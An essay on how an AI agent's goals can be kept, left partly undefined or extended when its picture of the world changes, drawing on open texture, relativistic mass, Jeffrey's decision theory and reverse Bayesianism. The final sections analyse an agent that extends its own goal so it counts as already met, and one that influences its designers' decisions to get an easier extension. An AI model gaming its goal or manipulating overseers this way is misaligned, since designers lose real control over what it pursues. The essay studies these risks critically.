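*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) fairly summarizes the field: it is unclear how far the hypothesis holds, but most results find that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge to some extent. Among the possible reasons it lists are that training tends to favor simple representations and that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. Both would apply to artificial agents generally, which is encouraging.

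None of these scores measures mediation or redundancy, so a high score doesn't show that a given goal would translate. Most of the tests also use static images and text. An agent would pursue a goal using a model of how the world responds to actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that such models remain largely unexplored. A more direct test would train one network on data from a classical simulation and another on data from a quantum simulation, then check whether the second network's variables determine the first network's temperature variable.

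## Leaving a goal partly undefined and extending it later

Translation is meant to give a goal a value in whatever world the agent discovers. Designers could instead leave the goal undefined in some worlds and have someone supply a value if the agent discovers one of them. The agent would then need a way to act until the value is supplied, and whoever supplies it would need a standard for choosing it.

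### Open texture

In the 1945 paper that introduced open texture, Friedrich Waismann asked what we should say if the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define Waismann's concept. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

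Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we know where its unclear cases lie and can agree on a cutoff, such as 1.835 meters. With open texture, we don't know where the unclear cases will come from, so we can't settle them in advance. Simon Blackburn's example is "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the pregnancy, so nobody had to decide which of these made her the mother. An agent built then to notify each newborn's mother would have had a goal with a target for every birth it could encounter, but that goal would have no target for some births today, when one woman provides the ovum and another carries the pregnancy.

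Waismann also imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. This example is less convincing, because on Putnam's view the substance's hidden structure determines whether it is gold. Shapiro and Roberts call this the received view of natural-kind terms, but they note that it works only in worlds sufficiently like ours, with the same underlying divisions between kinds. A goal about gold therefore still applies after many surprising discoveries in chemistry, but perhaps not in a world with different physics.

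According to Margalit, in *Open Texture*, Waismann argues that no set of rules can settle every possible case because we can't envisage every possible case. That doesn't follow, since a rule can cover cases nobody has envisaged. Unless Kripke's skeptic is right, the rule for even numbers covers numbers that nobody has ever thought of. Whether a concept has a gap depends on what people's usage determines, not on what they know or can foresee. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* similarly objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. An example shows that a concept has a gap only if it would remain unsettled for someone who knew all the facts. The radioactive gold example probably fails this test, but "mother" seems to pass, since no further biology would reveal which of the two women the old word applied to.

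### Newton's "mass"

Physics supplies a real example. Newtonians believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass stays the same however fast it moves. In relativity, no single quantity fits both beliefs. Rest mass, *m*, is the same at every speed, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the momentum. Relativistic mass, *M*, does give the momentum, but it grows with speed:

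*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that nothing determined which of the two quantities Newtonians were referring to. In the terms that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, their word "mass" partially referred to both.

Suppose that engineers before Einstein told an agent to keep a probe's mass below 1,100 kilograms. The probe has a rest mass of 1,000 kilograms and a relativistic mass that increases with its speed. At 30 kilometers per second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the sun, the two differ by about 5 milligrams. The agent meets the goal under either definition of mass until the probe reaches about 42% of the speed of light. At 60%, the relativistic mass is 1,250 kilograms, so the agent has met the goal only if "mass" means rest mass, and Newtonian usage of the word doesn't determine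 whether it does.

Conflicting measurements alone do not establish a tie. McGee (2005), in *Two Conceptions of Truth?*, points out that Einstein had to do more than show that different ways of measuring mass could disagree, because some might have been inaccurate. Someone could have held that "mass" always meant rest mass, and that fast bodies only seem heavier. The case for two quantities was that each had a useful place in the new theory. Without a similar test, an agent could mistake any faulty instrument for a gap in its goal.

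Designers may also find it hard to foresee a gap. Shapiro and Roberts trace some cases of open texture to presuppositions that fail, such as the assumption that one woman fills all the roles of a mother. Designers could list a goal's presuppositions and have the agent stop when one fails. But as McGee remarks, people wouldn't have been aware of assuming that mass doesn't depend on speed.

Field later added in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss, so our own terms could be indeterminate in ways we can't yet detect. Steve Leeds objects that we can say this only about the terms of earlier theories. His objection relies on a view of reference in which our own word "mass" refers to mass and nothing else, more or less by definition. Even if Leeds is right, an agent whose new theory contains two kinds of mass would still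 have to choose one.

Goals about minds could have similar gaps. Suppose an agent has to respect people's beliefs, and psychologists then discover that no inner states cause behavior the way beliefs supposedly do. Stich and two colleagues argued in 1990 that there would then be no beliefs. Stich later decided that there is no fact of the matter, and Papineau (1996) agrees in *Theory-Dependent Terms*. The answer depends on whether the assumption about causes is part of the definition of "belief".

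### Success, failure and neither

Some philosophers think gaps of this kind are impossible. Michael Glanzberg, developing an argument of Michael Dummett's, holds that every assertion has a purpose and either achieves it or doesn't, so an assertion that isn't true has failed. This reasoning seems to fit goals at least as well. If the fast probe isn't a success, it must be a failure, and the goal has a value after all.

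In *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, Soames (2023) replies with an invented language. The inhabitants of an island agree that certain blue things are "bluege" and that certain green things are not. One shade between blue and green doesn't occur on the island. Four barely distinguishable shades separate it from the least blue of the bluege things, and four separate it from the bluest of the green things, so it is equally similar to both groups. The islanders' agreement doesn't cover this shade, and even someone who knew every relevant fact would have no better reason to call it bluege than not.

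On this account, people shouldn't call something of this shade bluege, because they should assert only what they know, and nobody could know this. It doesn't follow that the assertion is untrue. Likewise, an agent that brings about an undefined outcome shouldn't report success, but that doesn't mean it has failed.

Soames also distinguishes being bluege from being *determinately* bluege. A thing is determinately bluege if the rules of the language and the other facts together require the word to apply to it. Designers could use this distinction to close a gap on purpose. If the goal is to collect determinately bluege things, an item of the in-between shade counts as a failure, whereas a goal of collecting bluege things leaves that case undecided.

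### Must every case have an answer?

Writers on the Alignment Forum disagreed about this in the comments on *Implications of automated ontology identification*. One example, from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is an AI that controls a vault protecting a diamond. People want to know whether the diamond is still there, including in cases they can't judge for themselves.

The post describes a hypothetical method that learns to answer such a question from cases that people find easy to label. The method is guaranteed never to answer yes when the true answer is no, and always to find at least one correct yes beyond the labeled cases. People could add each new yes to the labeled cases and run the method again. If it never got stuck, it would apparently end up with the right answer to every case, including those where people would have to revise their concept of a diamond. How they should revise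 it depends on what they value, but the labels contain no information about their values. The post gives this as a reason to doubt that any method could have both guarantees, but does not prove it.

Several commenters criticized the repetition. One described a method for classifying essays that only ignores a blank space at the end. Each round lets it classify slightly longer essays, so it can keep improving forever without learning anything about the difficult ones. Others thought a real method could offer about 99% certainty at best. At that rate, if the rounds were independent, the chance of no mistakes would fall to about one half after 69 rounds. One commenter therefore blamed the apparent paradox on treating the method's guesses as being as reliable as the original labels. Confidence should instead fall as the method moves further from the labeled cases.

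The commenter who described the essay classifier preferred to argue that two situations could share all their labeled cases but have different correct answers for a new case, so a safe method could never answer yes to that case. The reply was that this argument would also rule out learning to tell cats from dogs. People do learn each other's concepts from a few examples.

The commenter who suggested that the true function might be partial also explained how an agent could use such a function. A planner can look for plans that leave the diamond unambiguously safe, without ever having to classify a diamond that somebody has taken apart and rebuilt. Similarly, we can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding which possible arrangements of molecules are people.

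To do this, the planner has to recognize which cases are unambiguous. In reply to a related comment, one of the post's defenders described surgery that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog couldn't use any food on Earth and would starve. Doing the same to a diamond wouldn't matter. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would probably think both cases were clear. A system with information about what people want from dogs and diamonds could determine that only the dog calls for caution.

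The example shows that finding where a partial function stops being defined can be as hard as finding the line between yes and no, though it doesn't show that concepts must have an answer for every case. Leaving a goal partly undefined helps with gaps that the agent can recognize, as it could with the fast probe once it had learned relativity, but it wouldn't have saved the dog.

### Acting on every completion

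An agent can act on a partial function without choosing a completion if it relies only on rankings of plans that hold on every completion. Philosophers of language treat vague words similarly. McGee holds that speakers' practices pick out a family of acceptable interpretations, not just one. If Clare is a borderline case of poverty, "Clare is poor" is true on some of these interpretations and false on others, but "Clare is poor or Clare is not poor" is true on all of them. Likewise, one plan can be better than another on every completion even if neither has a definite score.

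Suppose an agent has to fill a tank with water, and that success is worth 1 and failure 0. There are four possible outcomes. A tank of ordinary lake water is a success and an empty tank is a failure. The goal has no value for a tank of water made with radioactive oxygen, or for a tank of liquid made of some unfamiliar kind of particle. Write *r* and *n* for the values that a completion assigns to the radioactive water and the unfamiliar liquid. The agent has three possible sources, with these probabilities for each outcome:

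| Source | Lake water | Empty tank | Radioactive water | Unfamiliar liquid | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.3*r* + 0.1*n* |
| Well | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 + 0.3*r* |
| Barge | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

If each open outcome must be either a success or a failure, there are four completions:

| *r* | *n* | Spring | Well | Barge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
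| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If only the spring and the well are available, the agent should choose the spring, which scores 0.2 or 0.3 higher on every completion. The well's best score is higher than the spring's worst, but those scores belong to different completions. The spring still leads if partial success is allowed, because its lead is 0.2 + 0.1*n*, which is positive for every *n* between 0 and 1.

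If the barge is available too, the best plan depends on the completion. The spring is better if radioactive water counts as water, and the barge is better if it doesn't.

The agreement about the spring and the well also depends on limits to the value of an open outcome. If the unfamiliar liquid could dissolve the tank and the town around it, a completion might assign it −5. The spring would then be worse than the well by 0.3. If an agent allowed every conceivable completion, very few rankings would hold on all of them. Designers therefore have to set bounds on the value of outcomes they have never imagined, unless the goal allows only success or failure.

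### When the completions disagree

The planner from the forum discussion would choose the barge, because it counts only unambiguous successes. In effect, it completes the goal by scoring both open outcomes 0. That may be sensible, but the planner could miss a better outcome if the designers would have been happy with radioactive water. In a world so unfamiliar that every outcome is open, all plans would score 0 and the planner would have no reason to prefer any of them.

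The agent could ask its designers. If asking doesn't lower its score and they always answer, then asking before choosing is at least as good as any other plan on every completion. But if asking lowers the score by 0.05 and the designers say that radioactive water doesn't count, the agent scores 0.65, when it could have scored 0.7 by choosing the barge immediately. So a rule that requires agreement among all completions may not even determine whether the agent should ask.

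A series of choices can also go wrong even when each one is permissible. Suppose the agent has booked the barge and is offered access to the spring in exchange. It may accept, since neither source is better on every completion. It is then offered an older barge in exchange for the spring. The older barge brings lake water with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The agent may accept again, because 0.6 is better than the spring's 0.5 on the first completion. It has now gone from 0.7 to 0.6 on every completion. It could avoid this by refusing anything that is worse on every completion than an option it gave up earlier, but then its choices would depend on its past offers as well as its goal.

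### Values for propositions

If somebody later extends the goal, the old goal should limit how they do it. One limit comes from similarity. On Soames's account of ordinary color words, if I call a borderline object blue and my listeners accept this, the word also comes to cover everything noticeably bluer. Similarly, designers who accept a diamond in which a tenth of the carbon is radioactive should presumably accept one in which only a twentieth is.

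The decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey adds a limit on numerical values. Jeffrey assigned utilities to propositions, such as "the crystal is a diamond", instead of to complete worlds. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, the utility of "*A* or *B*" is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*U*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*U*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

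Suppose "the crystal is a diamond" is worth 10. The agent then learns about carbon-14 and divides the proposition into two, according to whether the diamond is stable or radioactive. If the crystal is a diamond, it is stable with probability 0.9 and radioactive with probability 0.1. The utilities *u* and *v* of these two cases must satisfy

0.9*u* + 0.1*v* = 10.

The pair (10, 10) satisfies this equation, and so does (11, 1), since 9.9 + 0.1 = 10. Designers who don't care about radioactivity would choose the first pair, and designers who dislike it might choose the second. The old goal rules out (12, 10), which averages 11.8, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining pairs is right.

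The equation constrains the common case much more than the rare one. If every utility lies between 0 and 20, *u* must be between about 8.9 and 11.1, but *v* can be anything from 0 to 20. With realistic numbers the difference would be far larger, because even in living things only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14. The old goal would put almost no constraint on the value of a crystal of pure carbon-14, yet an agent that manufactures materials might be able to make such crystals in bulk.

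The agent should still prefer a diamond picked at random to anything worth 8, because the diamond is worth 10 on every pair that satisfies the equation. The goal doesn't yet determine whether the agent should give up anything to exclude the radioactive diamonds.

Jeffrey's rule applies to the values an agent has at one time. To use it across a discovery, we have to assume that drawing the new distinction didn't change the value of the original proposition, which is reasonable if the agent has learned nothing else. But suppose the agent adopts (11, 1) and later finds that half of all diamonds are radioactive. The value of "the crystal is a diamond" should then fall to 6. To keep it at 10, the agent would have to change *u* or *v* whenever it learned how common each kind was.

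Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory to argue that an agent's preferences don't need to refer to complete worlds. The opposing view, which Demski calls reductive utility, starts with every possible physical configuration of the universe and assigns a number to each. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function must include a way to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. When the agent's theory of physics changes, the set of possible configurations changes too, and the function is no longer defined on the right inputs.

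In Jeffrey's theory, a world would be a proposition that settles every question. There may be no such propositions, since it may always be possible to add detail. The theory treats tables and quarks alike because the agent infers both from experience. The agent can therefore keep a goal defined by the proposition "the crystal is a diamond" while its theory of matter changes.

Demski also uses this approach for goals that are hard to compute. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. A program that evaluates complete histories would search for the day of the press and run forever if there was none. An agent that evaluates propositions needs only a probability that it will eventually press the button, which it can update each day. A reviewer of the essay points out that this probability can also be impossible to compute, for example if the button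 gets pressed only when a randomly chosen program halts.

More seriously, the same reviewer objects that the essay only hints at a solution to the ontology problem. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations should change the values of those propositions. The criticism is fair, because although Jeffrey's theory doesn't require a final ontology, it assumes a fixed stock of propositions. A chemist in 1750, for example, had no propositions about neutrons.

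### Growing awareness

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a theory for agents that discover new possibilities. They define a state as a list of the outcomes that each available act would have. If an agent can draw from a spring or a well, and either can yield fresh or salt water, there are 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third possible outcome, such as an unfamiliar liquid, there are 3² = 9. If it discovers a third source instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state divides in two.

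Karni and Vierø's rule for revising probabilities, which they call reverse Bayesianism, preserves the relative probabilities of the old states. Suppose the first four states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent now gives the five new ones a total of 0.2. The old states then have probabilities of 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which an agent rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If a discovery splits the old states into parts, the ratios between the old states' total probabilities stay the same.

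The theory also assumes that the agent ranks gambles over the old outcomes as before, so those outcomes keep their utilities. The agent's preferences after the discovery determine both the utility of the new outcome, which the old preferences do not restrict, and the total probability of the new states.

Suppose fresh water is worth 10 and salt water 0, and the spring had a 0.7 chance of yielding fresh water. The agent preferred the spring, worth 7, to a delivery worth 6. Now suppose that in all the new states with any probability, the spring yields the unfamiliar liquid, which is worth *v*. The spring's chance of yielding fresh water falls to 0.56, so its value is

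0.56 × 10 + 0.2*v* = 5.6 + 0.2*v*.

It remains better than the delivery only if *v* is greater than 2. An economist could infer *v* from the agent's choices, but someone building an agent has to supply *v* or decide who will.

Keeping the old ratios isn't always right either, because a discovery is often evidence about other things. If the unfamiliar liquid seeps out of salt-bearing rock, finding it is also a reason to expect more salt, so the agent would have to do some ordinary learning as well.

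The system in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) can revise its ontology and its ideas about its goal together. It receives pixels and rewards from an unfamiliar game, and has to work out what kinds of objects the game contains, how they behave and what earns a reward. It writes its hypotheses as a program whose reward rule refers to the objects it has inferred. When the program makes a wrong prediction, the system can revise the object types, the mechanics and the reward rule. With this method, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 cleared 20 of 25 games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and raised its score, which measures efficiency relative to human players, from 1.5% to 78.4%.

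Revising everything together can evidently work well when a right answer already exists. Each game has its own rule for rewards, so a wrong hypothesis about the rule eventually produces a wrong prediction. No such test could correct the value chosen for *v*, because the original goal doesn't specify a right one.

### The same goal or a new one

A critic could therefore say that choosing *v* after the discovery replaces the original goal with a new one that agrees with it on familiar cases. Such agreement isn't enough to make two goals the same, since a quus-like goal would also agree on those cases. Soames's example of the islanders gives the critic some support, because how to extend "bluege" is a question for them to consider in the future, separate from what the word already covers.

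The natural reply is that using a concept has always involved choices like this. On Soames's account, the rules for "blue" leave gaps that speakers may fill during a conversation, and filling one doesn't change the rules of the language. According to Shapiro and Roberts, whole communities can likewise decide the new case, let the word acquire two uses, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass alone, and few people would say that they changed the subject. If the reply is right, a goal stated in ordinary words includes permission to settle open cases, and the agent can keep the same goal when someone settles one.

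Even so, not every difficulty is a reason to divide a concept. In McGee's example from Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus proposes that justice is the advantage of the stronger. Socrates could have avoided a dispute by accepting this as one of several conceptions of justice, but he rejected the proposal. An agent with the goal of treating people justly shouldn't adopt a second kind of justice whenever the first is inconvenient.

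The reply works better for speakers than for an agent acting alone. When speakers extend "blue", the extension takes effect only if their listeners accept it. An agent that extends its own goal without supervision has no listeners, and it would score best by choosing an extension under which it has already met the goal. If its tank were full of an unfamiliar liquid, it could decide that the liquid is water and stop working. That extension might still agree with every past verdict, satisfy Jeffrey's averaging rule and preserve all the old ratios. Therefore only somebody else, most obviously the designers, should be allowed to extend the goal.

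If it does, we can write the extended goal as a mapping again. We let the environment *e* include the designers' later decisions, and let *g*(*e*) be the target they settle on. The mapping then has a value for an open case as long as the designers are still there and reach a decision. But the agent can influence those decisions, unlike the history that fixed what Oscar meant by "water". The agent might find it much easier to persuade the designers to accept the unfamiliar liquid than to find a lake. The designers could count only decisions that the agent had not influenced, but they may depend on the agent for everything they know about the new world. In that case, they would have to specify in advance which kinds of influence are acceptable.
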